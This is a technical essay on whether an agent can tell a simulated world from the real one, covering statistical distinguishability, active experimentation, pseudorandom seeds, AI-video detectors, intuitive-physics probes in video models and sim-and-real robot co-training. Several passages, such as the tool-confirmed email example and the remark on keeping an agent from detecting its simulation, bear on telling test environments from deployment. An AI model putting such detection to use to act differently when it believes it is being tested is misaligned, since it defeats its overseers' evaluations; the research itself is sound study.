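The same policy can live through many different histories in the same world, because chance plays a part in both. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give the probability of a history as a product with two factors per step, one for the agent's choice and one for the world's response. Adapted to an agent that sees only observations, the probability of a history $h$ in the real world, after a given first observation, is

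$$P(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;W_{\text{real}}(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $W_{\text{real}}$ gives the probability of the next observation $z_{t+1}$. Replacing $W_{\text{real}}$ with $W_{\text{sim}}$ gives the probability $Q(h)$ of the same history in the simulation.

Total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set $A$ of histories:

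$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_h|P(h)-Q(h)|$$

It runs from 0, when every history is equally likely in both worlds, to 1, when no history can occur in both.

Suppose a fair coin decides which world the agent enters. Its best strategy is to name the world in which its history was more likely, and this is right with probability $\tfrac12\sum_h\max(P(h),Q(h))$. The larger and smaller of the two probabilities, summed over all histories, add up to 2, and they differ by $2\,\mathrm{TV}$. The sum of the larger ones is therefore $1+\mathrm{TV}$, and

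$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

For example, a real door might stick one time in ten, while its simulated copy never sticks. After one attempt to open the door, the distance is 0.1 and the best test is right 55% of the time. That test is to answer "real" if the door sticks, which is always right, and "simulated" if it opens, which is only slightly better than a guess.

The likelihood ratio $Q(h)/P(h)$ expresses the strength of the evidence in a particular history. Multiplying it by the odds before the test gives the odds afterwards:

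$$\frac{\Pr(\text{sim}\mid h)}{\Pr(\text{real}\mid h)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{sim})}{\Pr(\text{real})}\times\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

Each time a door opens smoothly, the likelihood ratio is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. After 44 smooth openings in a row, the combined ratio is about 100, so an agent that began with even odds should put the odds of a simulation at about 100 to 1. Because the ratio multiplies the starting odds, an agent that began at 1 to 100 would now be at about even odds.

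The policy's factors are the same in $P$ and $Q$, so they cancel in the ratio. The agent's choices are therefore not evidence about which world it is in, but they determine which responses it sees.

### Sixteen drops of a ball

A ball dropped from 1 metre lands after $\sqrt{2/g}$ seconds. That is 0.452 seconds under real gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, and 0.471 seconds in a simulation where gravity is 9.0. If the agent's timing error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, the expected times differ by almost exactly one standard deviation.

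The best test compares the measured time with the midpoint, 0.461 seconds. For two normal distributions of equal width, *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives the distance as

$$\mathrm{TV}=2\,\Phi(\Delta/2)-1$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. One drop gives a distance of 0.38, so the test is wrong 31% of the time. A reading of 0.48 seconds, for instance, is only about two and a half times as likely under weak gravity as under real gravity.

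If the timing errors are independent, averaging the times of $n$ drops reduces the standard deviation to $0.02/\sqrt n$ seconds.

| Drops | Gap in standard deviations | Total variation | Error rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.9999 | 0.0035% |

This calculation assumes that the agent knows both expected fall times, which requires knowing the strength of real gravity and the height of the drop. The fall time depends only on the ratio of height to gravity, so a 1-metre drop under weak gravity takes as long as a 1.09-metre drop under real gravity. An agent whose idea of a metre could be 9% off could not tell the two worlds apart even after a million drops. A clock that always registers the landing 20 milliseconds late would also make real gravity look weak, and averaging over many drops would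 not remove this constant error.

Earth's gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so an agent that doesn't know its latitude could not conclude that a reading of 9.80 m/s² was artificial, however precisely it measured.

### Small differences add up

Most differences between a good simulator and reality are much smaller than this one, but a long history can reveal them if they persist. Suppose the average of some sensor reading is off by a hundredth of the noise. With one reading, the best test is right 50.2% of the time. Averaging more readings makes the gap grow relative to the noise, in proportion to the square root of their number, so it takes 160,000 independent readings to reach the certainty of the sixteen drops. A sensor that reports 30 times a second produces that many in an hour and a half.

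For histories in general, the quantity that adds up is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is the average of $\ln(P(h)/Q(h))$ over histories from the real world, or the evidence against the simulation that the agent can expect to collect there. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a formula for worlds whose state the agent can see. If the rules stay the same from step to step, it becomes

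$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_P[N_{s,a}]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

$N_{s,a}$ is the number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Each visit adds its own small amount. One drop of the ball adds $\Delta^2/2$, or 0.49, so sixteen drops add 7.9.

The summed divergence also sets a minimum error rate for every test. An inequality in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) implies that, with even starting odds, this minimum is at least $\tfrac14e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)}$. An error rate of 1% therefore requires a total divergence of at least $\ln 25$, or about 3.2. Each reading from the sensor that is off by a hundredth of the noise adds 0.00005, so no method of analysis can reach 1% with fewer than about 64,000 readings.

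A builder who knew how long an agent would stay in a simulation could use this arithmetic to keep the agent from detecting it. Over a million readings, a difference of one ten-thousandth of the noise grows to only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the best test is still wrong 48% of the time.

In the formula, an action the agent never takes adds nothing. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use this principle to build worlds that are hard to learn. In the simplest, the agent waits in one place, chooses when to leave, and then chooses an action. Good and bad endings are equally likely, except that one combination of moment and action has slightly better odds. With 10 moments and 10 actions, there are 100 combinations. If the special one has a 60% chance of a good ending, an agent that knew which combination to test would need about 390 attempts to match the certainty of the sixteen drops.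 An agent that chose at random would need about 39,000, and one that always left at the wrong moment would never detect the difference.

### Choosing the experiment

An agent that only watches depends on informative events happening in front of it. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) traces the difference between watching and experimenting to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herman Chernoff. In Wald's theory of sequential testing, the tester receives one fixed kind of observation and decides when to stop. Chernoff's 1959 theory also lets the tester choose each experiment. This choice cannot lower the best achievable success rate, because the tester can still choose just to watch.

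The choice of experiment can make the two worlds much easier to tell apart. The gap between their fall times grows with the square root of the height, so a 4-metre drop doubles the gap from a 1-metre drop. Ignoring air resistance, one drop from 16 metres distinguishes them as well as sixteen drops from 1 metre. A pendulum works even better. A 1-metre pendulum takes 2.006 seconds per swing under real gravity and 2.094 under weak gravity, so over ten swings the difference reaches 0.88 seconds, or 44 times the timing error. Varying the drop height also exposes the slow clock, because its delay is the same at every height, while the effect of weak gravity grows with height. Neither method helps an agent with the wrong idea of a metre, because fall times and pendulum swings both depend only on the ratio of length to gravity.

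Whether the agent should change its plan as results come in depends on how many worlds are possible. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, show that with two worlds and a fixed, large number of observations, an agent can do essentially as well as possible by repeating the most informative experiment, but with three worlds an adaptive plan can be strictly better. The three-world case is more realistic, since an agent that suspects it is in a simulation seldom knows which part of it is wrong.

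Suppose the alternatives to reality are a simulator with weak gravity and one with a slippery table. Dropping a ball adds 0.5 to the divergence from the first and nothing to the second, while pushing a block adds nothing to the first and 0.2 to the second. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that Chernoff treated the choice of experiments as a game in which the tester picks a mixture of experiments and an opponent picks the alternative that this mixture is worst at excluding. Here the tester should spend two trials in seven on the ball and five in seven on the block, which needs more trials because each one reveals less. Both alternatives then become less credible at the same rate, about 0.14 per trial.

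Roboticists already use this kind of reasoning to fit a simulator to a real object. *ASID* (2024) describes a robot that first learns, in simulation, which movements would reveal most about unknown quantities such as mass and friction. The robot then performs those movements once in reality and estimates the quantities from the result. The method chooses movements that maximise Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of histories changes when one of these quantities changes slightly.

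Limits on an agent's actions can completely hide a difference between two worlds. The one-kilogram block that resists a push of up to 4.9 newtons would resist only 3.9 if its friction coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.5. Under the ideal rules of friction, an agent whose arm can push with only 3 newtons will never tell the two coefficients apart, because the block stays still in both cases.

Limits on the senses can do the same. If a camera takes 25 pictures a second and the ball is always released exactly as it takes one, both the slow and the fast ball land between the eleventh and twelfth pictures after release. Repeating the drop gives the same result. It would help if the moment of release varied randomly by a little, because the slower ball would sometimes still be falling in a picture where the faster one had landed, and the frequencies would reveal the difference. In most cases, though,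 noise makes the task harder. Five times as much timing error would require 400 drops instead of sixteen.

### Differences that no feasible test finds

Total variation measures how well the best test can tell two worlds apart, regardless of how much computation the test needs. Real agents have limited time and memory, and some differences are undetectable by any agent with such limits.

The idea comes from cryptography. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes a way to encrypt a single bit in which 0 and 1 each have many possible encodings. The intended receiver can always decode the message, so no encoding of 0 is also an encoding of 1, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of encodings is 1. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could therefore always tell them apart, but one with realistic computing power can do no better than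 guess if a certain problem in number theory is as hard as it seems.

Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, gives the general definition. Let $X_k$ and $Y_k$ be distributions over strings of $k$ bits. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test $A$ and every power $c$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(X_k)=1]-\Pr[A(Y_k)=1]\big|<\frac{1}{k^c}$$

once $k$ is large enough. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. Total variation is the largest value that the left side can take over all tests, so the definition differs only in leaving out the tests that would take too long.

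Andrew Yao applied the idea to randomness. A sequence is pseudorandom if no efficient test can distinguish it from fair coin tosses. This matters for simulated worlds because programs usually generate noise from a short starting value called a seed. Suppose a simulator expands a 128-bit seed into a long stream of noise, and the agent sees 1,000 bits of it. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences can occur in the simulation, so a truly random source would almost never produce one of them. An agent that could try every seed could therefore tell the two worlds apart almost every time. However, at a billion billion seeds a second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years.

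An agent doesn't have to try every seed if the generator has a weakness. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on sequences from a family of generators called PCGs. One of these is the default in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The transformers learned to predict sequences from generators whose settings they had not seen in training. For the largest generators, which had $2^{22}$ internal states, they needed about 1,024 outputs, half the square root of the number of states, to predict with more than 90% accuracy.

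NumPy's version has a modulus of $2^{128}$. If the same relationship held at that size, which nobody has tested, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs, or almost 300 years of observation at a billion a second. Tao and Barkeshli mention published attacks that work differently and require knowing some of the generator's settings. Feasibility therefore depends on the agent's knowledge as well as its computing power, and an agent that knew which software ran its world would have an advantage. However, an agent rarely sees raw random numbers. It sees pixels or joint readings that the simulator has rounded after adding noise.

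Nobody has proved that differences of this kind exist in general. Goldwasser reports a theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if there are pairs of distributions that are far apart, efficient to produce and computationally indistinguishable. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, but proving it would also settle the open problem of whether P equals NP.

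Goldwasser adds that the definition also works for resources other than time, such as memory. For example, a simple robot policy that responds only to the current camera image cannot compare two drops of a ball, so it would miss weak gravity that a person could detect with a stopwatch and a notebook.

Cryptography could at most hide the source of the noise in an otherwise accurate world. It would not hide a simulator's careless errors, such as a still scene whose pixels never waver or a cup that vanishes, which take very little computation to detect.

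### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Even if an agent can tell two worlds apart, it may have no reason to act differently in them. Suppose the agent rolls a ball off a 1-metre table into a bin. At 1 metre per second, the ball lands 45 centimetres from the table under real gravity and 47 under weak gravity. A bin 20 centimetres wide, centred between those points, catches it in both worlds. The agent could identify its world with sixteen drops, but it would still roll the ball the same way. If the target were only 1 centimetre wide, a roll that hit it in one world would miss it in the other.

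The simulation lemma limits how much a difference can matter. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with each later step counting for less by a factor $\gamma$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and be the same in both worlds, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two worlds' next-state distributions at any step. The original lemma bounds the difference in value by $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a tighter bound:

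$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the greatest possible value is 100. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the values differ by at most 9. If $\delta$ is 0.01, they can differ by about 50, whereas the original lemma allowed 99, almost the whole range. Lobel and Parr construct a worst case to show that no tighter general bound is possible. In one world the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state from which it never receives reward again. A policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound.

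A small difference per step thus guarantees a limited effect, but a large difference can still have a small one. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static is easy to recognise, yet every policy earns the same reward in it as in the real room. They argue that a simulator with limited capacity should use it for what affects reward rather than for fooling an observer.

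Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) make this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To plan, an agent takes an estimate $v$ of how good each state is and calculates the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and every estimate the agent will use. The more policies and estimates it uses, the fewer models remain equivalent to the real world, until only a perfect one is left. For example, a robot that washes dishes can ignore the static unless it also has to report whether the television works.

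It is more troublesome when a difference matters a great deal but leaves no trace in the agent's history. Suppose an agent sends an email through a software tool, and the tool confirms that the message was sent. In a test environment the message goes nowhere, while in actual use a person reads it. If the confirmation is the same in both worlds and nobody answers the email, the total variation distance is zero and no test can separate the two worlds. The version of the simulation lemma above doesn't apply here, because it assumes equal rewards. Lobel and Parr's full bound includes a term for differences in reward. If those differences can be as large as the rewards themselves, the bound allows the two values to differ by any amount up to the maximum.

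## What perception models recognise by watching

Some AI systems receive images or video but take no actions. They cannot test a world by dropping a ball or looking behind a door, so they have to judge it from what they are shown. Such a system can recognise a simulated world by traces of the process that made the images, such as missing sensor noise, or by events that could not happen in nature, such as a ball passing through a wall. Current systems are much better at detecting the traces than the impossible events.

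### Guessing where a photograph came from

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced an experiment called "Name That Dataset". They trained a program on photographs from several research collections and then had it guess which collection a new photograph came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visible world, the program could do no better than chance.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and three very large collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of photographs it had not seen, where guessing would give 33%. This surprised them and many of their early readers, because each collection looks varied and the three look much alike. Accuracy was still 78% when only the network's last layer was trained to tell the collections apart, so the earlier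 layers had picked up most of the relevant information while being trained on a different task.

The differences can be in parts of a picture that nobody looks at. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network that was given only a 20 by 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each portrait in a set. The squares did not show the face, yet the network recognised the people far better than chance. To find out which cues matter, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) removes one kind of information at a time. For example, converting photographs to depth maps keeps the layout but discards texture, so a classifier trained on the maps shows how much the layout alone reveals.

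A classifier's accuracy sets a minimum for how distinguishable two sources are. If the sources are equally common, 90% accuracy means the total variation distance between them is at least 0.8. Low accuracy proves much less, because a better classifier might still tell them apart.

Researchers now use dataset classification to look for bias in many kinds of data, including brain scans and pictures of licence plates, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). Such bias also matters for simulated worlds, because a classifier that separates simulated from real images with 99% accuracy may have learned a difference that has little to do with simulation, such as one set being JPEG files and the other PNG. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, guarded against this by converting all their videos, real and generated, to the same compression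 format.

### Traces of a generator

Many image generators compute a small picture and enlarge it, which can leave faint regularities between neighbouring pixels. The detector NPR looks for these regularities directly. Another detector, FreDect, splits the image into coarse and fine wave patterns, where anything that repeats at a fixed spacing shows up as a peak.

Some newer detectors use a generative model to analyse the video. *DBINDS* (2025) runs a diffusion model backwards to estimate the noise from which it would have generated the video, and looks for patterns in that noise. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) uses the errors a model makes when it rebuilds the video. *TRACE* (2026) measures "velocity", meaning the direction in which a generator would shift a noisy picture to make it cleaner, rather than the speed of anything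 in the scene, and checks whether it stays consistent from frame to frame.

Detectors can also use motion. AIGVDet combines the frames with optical flow, an estimate of how far each patch moves from one frame to the next. But this still captures only statistical patterns of movement. A detector can learn that generated motion is unusually smooth without learning how fast a ball should fall.

### Unfamiliar generators and compressed files

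Most of these traces are specific to particular generators. Ma and colleagues tested 33 detectors on videos from 31 generators. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated video higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. They trained ten of the detectors, all general video classifiers, on generated videos from Open-Sora alone. Nine of the ten scored at least 98.8% on new Open-Sora videos. The ten detectors' average scores across 20 open-source generators ranged from 66 to 84%, and the best score on Wan 2.1 was 76%.

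NPR fell further, from 100% on Open-Sora to 48% on Wan 2.1 and 24% on AnimateDiff. A score of 24% is worse than guessing, because the detector usually rated the real video as more likely to be fake than the generated one. The pattern it had learned from Open-Sora must have been weaker in AnimateDiff's videos than in camera footage.

Later detectors do better. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) reports accuracy on 29 generators absent from the detectors' training data. On four of them, including recent versions of Hunyuan and Wan, the paper's own detector, Forge, was right 97 to 99% of the time. A detector based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached 91 to 98%, and AIGVDet only 56 to 71%. If the test on FastWan 2.2 contained equal numbers of real and generated videos, the published scores imply that AIGVDet caught about 12% of the generated ones and raised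 hardly any false alarms, which means it accepted most videos from this unfamiliar generator as real rather than guessing at random.

Compression can also remove the traces, because it saves space by discarding fine detail. In the common H.264 format, a higher constant rate factor (CRF) means stronger compression and a smaller, rougher file. *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026), whose detector magnifies faint noise, reports 74% accuracy at CRF 30, a drop of up to 16%. The reconstruction-error detector held up better. Its AUC averaged 97% on uncompressed videos from four generators, hardly changed under compression, and stayed above 92% at CRF 28 on a second collection. Detectors built for still images do worse. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) found that their performance often drops sharply on single frames taken from videos, partly because of compression, resizing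 and blur unrelated to generation.

All these detectors learned from the output of neural generators. A conventional renderer leaves different traces, so a detector that recognises output from Wan and Hunyuan may well accept a game engine's scene as real. To detect such scenes, it would need to train on rendered images, perhaps including examples from each new renderer.

### Measuring surprise

To test whether a four-month-old baby understands that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, psychologists show the baby two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measure which one the baby looks at for longer. This is called a violation-of-expectation test. Researchers run it on video models by measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

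Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used a model called V-JEPA. It has an encoder $f$, which turns video into lists of numbers called representations, and a predictor $p$, which fills in the representation of a part that the model can't see. V-JEPA learned by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos, with no lessons in physics. The surprise at some moment is the distance $d$ between the predicted and the actual representation of the next few frames:

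$$S = d\big(p(f(x_{\text{past}})),\; f(x_{\text{future}})\big)$$

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In the first video it comes out on the other side, and in the second it vanishes. The model passes if its surprise score is higher for the second video, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

V-JEPA passed on 98% of video pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, which has simple animated scenes. It reached 66% on the GRASP benchmark and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two vision-language models did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA was good at detecting when an object vanished or stayed up without support, but it showed no clear advantage over untrained networks on collisions or solidity. On the private IntPhys test set, it matched or beat human volunteers on every property.

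The success did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made with Unreal Engine, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its scenes come in sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolls straight or changes course, and a brick either blocks the straight path or does not. The ball can roll straight on only if the brick isn't in the way, so a model can't tell whether a video is physically possible from the ball's motion alone.

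| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run on the main set, which gives the models an advantage in the comparison. The human figures are majority votes of three people per video. The researchers attribute the drop partly to memory, since a model that processes 16 frames at a time may no longer have access to the object by the time it should reappear. The models in the table are more than a year old, and newer versions may do better.

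The same approach can test video generators, which don't output a surprise score. *LikePhys* (2025) adds identical noise to a possible and an impossible video and measures how well the generator removes it from each. A generator that has learned the right physics should remove the noise better from the possible one.

### Looking inside the network

A model might contain information about physics that its prediction error doesn't reveal. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for this information by training probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and on VideoMAEv2. Each probe had to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos using only one layer's activations.

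Probes on the first layers of V-JEPA 2 did little better than guessing. Their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network in all three model sizes, peaked in the middle layers, and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

The researchers then used videos of a single rolling ball to see what else appeared at that depth. Probes could read the ball's speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only after the jump. V-JEPA 2 doesn't seem to store direction once and reuse it for every calculation, as a physics engine would, because the activations that carry direction hardly overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. Direction is also spread over dozens of independent components. When the researchers tried to change it to a target direction,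 adjusting one component left it more than 80 degrees off, while adjusting all of them brought it within half a degree.

The two abilities rely on some of the same parts of the network. At the depth where the jump occurs, some attention heads, which combine information from different places and times, concentrate on nearby patches and frames. When the researchers blocked attention between nearby frames there, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at naming objects in photographs fell only from 34% to 30%.

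It is less clear that the probes found physics. Probes that had to recognise videos with shuffled frames improved at the same depth in the network, and many IntPhys violations are sudden breaks, such as a cube turning into a cone. A network that detected any sudden break could pass much of the test without having learned that solid objects can't overlap.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tried probes of different power on the harder IntPhys 2. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. VideoMAE got 31% of scenes right with a simple linear probe and 74%, the best result of any model, with a probe that could compare different moments of the video. On a second benchmark of closely matched video pairs, V-JEPA went from 48% to 95%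 when the same kind of probe replaced the linear one. The networks hold useful information about these events, but extracting it takes a fairly capable probe trained on labelled examples. When the probe does more of the work, its success is weaker evidence of what the network itself can recognise.

### Surprised by the wrong thing

Prediction error rises whenever a video is hard to predict, whether or not physics is the reason. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes an experiment that separates physical violations from other causes. In its rendered videos, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only above the platform, and falling further is possible only above the gap.

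A large version of V-JEPA 2 had a higher prediction error, on average, when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. This made it appear to understand physics above the gap, but above the platform its error was lower when the ball passed through solid matter than when it landed. When Hristov and colleagues counted every error above a fixed threshold as a violation, the test was right 81% of the time above the gap and 27% above the platform. It flagged about 69% of all the videos that obeyed physics, including every one in which the platform stopped the ball. An agent that relied on this signal to detect a simulation would mistake an ordinary room for one whenever something landed on a table.

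*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its small world model has a higher prediction error when an object teleports than when nothing unusual happens. But Hristov and colleagues found that changing a colour also raised that model's error, even though the simulated objects moved the same way.

A model can get the correct result from the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the surprise in that region with the surprise over the whole picture. For one V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by small children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those pairs, only the whole-picture measure was right, so the evidence came from outside the marked region. On one type of violation, another model scored about 80% over the whole picture and 54% in the marked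 region.

### Asking a model what it saw

Vision-language models can be asked directly whether an event is possible. *PhyDetEx* (2025) found that most of them classify generated videos as physically plausible by default, and attributed this to a lack of impossible events in their training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, give a similar explanation: a model trained almost entirely on normal events is biased towards a normal interpretation, even when the video contradicts it. They built a library of physical rules and past examples from 3,482 videos and had the model check each new video against the closest matches. This improved several models without retraining.

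The bias varies with the prompt. All the models in *PhyDetEx* changed their answers substantially when the prompt changed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it rated videos of fluids. A benchmark can also reward a bias. *TRAVL* (2025) criticises an earlier test, Impossible Videos, in which each question offered one plausible answer and four implausible ones. The wording steered models towards an implausible answer even when they saw no video.

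Newer models still have trouble with measurements. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models frames from 131 clips of a person handling objects with a sensor-equipped gripper, and asked for the peak force in newtons. None was reliable, and they tended to give plausible numbers whatever the video showed. In *RoboJudge* (2026), leading models agreed poorly with people about the physics of generated robot videos, although a smaller model trained on human ratings did better. Even on clean renders, the best model in *Principia* was right only 67% of the time.

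Static scenes can be just as difficult. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) asked models to pick out the one thing that didn't fit a scene's geometry. With 5 to 10 labelled candidates, people were right 87% of the time, while GPT-5, the best model tested, was right 38% of the time. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but they would have a wide gap to close.

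### A fake picture and an impossible event

A game engine generated all 1,416 videos in IntPhys 2. A perfect detector of rendered images would label every one of them artificial, but it would score 50% at telling the possible events from the impossible ones. After ten examples of normal behaviour, people accepted the rendered look as ordinary and judged the events almost perfectly.

Real camera footage can also show unrealistic motion. If someone films a bouncing ball and plays the video backwards, the ball bounces higher and higher with nothing pushing it. Each frame still has the noise, blur and lighting of a real camera image, so a detector that examines frames one at a time will miss the problem, but a viewer who knows how balls bounce sees it at once.

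Hristov and colleagues measured something close to this difference inside a single network, V-JEPA 2. Linear probes easily identified which of four colour treatments a video had received (98% accuracy, against 25% by chance), but were only slightly better than chance at telling whether its events were possible (58%, against 50%). The researchers caution that the two tasks don't share a scale, and a colour treatment is a cruder mark than the traces a video generator leaves.

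A system can use the traces that a tool leaves in the pixels only if it has learned to recognise that tool or one like it. An impossible event is evidence of simulation whatever tool was used, but a good physics engine seldom produces one. If a developer combined a realistic camera model with slightly weak gravity, a detector trained on other generators would probably find no familiar trace, and a model that watches for impossible events would find nothing wrong, because balls would still fall to the floor.

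## Robot policies that learn to separate simulation from reality

A robot policy can benefit from recognising whether it is in a simulator or the real world, because the same push can move a block differently in each. Because a policy acts, experimenters can remove a cue that distinguishes the two and see whether its success rate changes. A change is better evidence of recognition than finding the cue in the policy's activations.

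### One task, two teachers

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that uses a single cylindrical rod to push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. The policy receives images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, along with the rod's position, and outputs where the rod should go next. It learns by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done well. It generates actions by denoising, the method that video models use to generate frames.

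A person steering the arm remotely supplied the real demonstrations, and a planning program supplied the simulated ones. The program's paths were close to optimal, unlike the person's. Its physics was also quasistatic, meaning that it ignored momentum, so the block stopped as soon as the rod did. Wei and colleagues trained each policy on a mixture of the two, an approach called co-training. With probability $\alpha$ the training program picked a real example, and otherwise a simulated one, so the policy learned to minimise

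$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sim}}$$

where each $L$ is the average error on one kind of demonstration.

With 10 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials on the real arm. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the best result to 14 of 20. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded every time without any simulated data. The team tested over 40 policies in more than 800 real trials, and 200 policies in more than 40,000 simulated ones.

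The researchers then trained probes on four of the real-world policies to tell simulated inputs from real ones. Probes trained on the observation embedding, the list of numbers into which the policy first converts its camera images, were right 100% of the time. Probes trained on the final activation, just before the policy outputs an action, were right 74% to 93% of the time.

The 100% is unsurprising, since renders and camera images differ in many ways that a network can detect without needing them. The figures for the final activation are more interesting, because each layer can discard information about the world that later layers cannot recover, yet much of this information survived to the end. Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies keep it because they need it to choose actions. The probes alone don't prove this. The final activation has to encode the coming movement, and the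 person and the planner moved differently, so a probe might have detected only which of them the policy was about to imitate.

### Taking away the visual cue

Testing whether the policies use the difference requires varying appearance and physics separately, which nobody can do with a real table. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the real table with a second simulator. It had warm light, shadows, human demonstrations and the fuller physics of the Drake engine, while the original simulator kept its white light, demonstrations from a planner and quasistatic physics. They trained the policies on demonstrations from both simulators and tested them in the second.

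Making the two simulators look the same raised the success rate when their physics matched and lowered it when their physics differed. When the physics differed, giving the policy a label identifying the simulator restored the success rate.

If the policies had not been using the visual difference, removing it should not have hurt them. The label contains nothing about light, shadows or the position of the block, so it could only restore information about which world the policy was in. That information was useful only when the two worlds called for different actions.

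Suppose, for example, that from a certain position the rod has to move 3 centimetres in the second simulator and 2 centimetres in the first. A denoising policy that cannot tell the simulators apart learns both distances for the same image and produces each about as often as it appeared in training. With 50 demonstrations from the second simulator, 2,000 equally long ones from the first and no reweighting, the policy would choose 2 centimetres about 98% of the time, even in the second simulator, where that distance is wrong.

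The reversal suggests that physics was the main reason for the result. The difference between the teachers might also explain part of it, since a policy could use the label to switch between imitating the person and imitating the planner. But that use of the label would help just as much when the physics matched, provided the planner still supplied the demonstrations from the first simulator.

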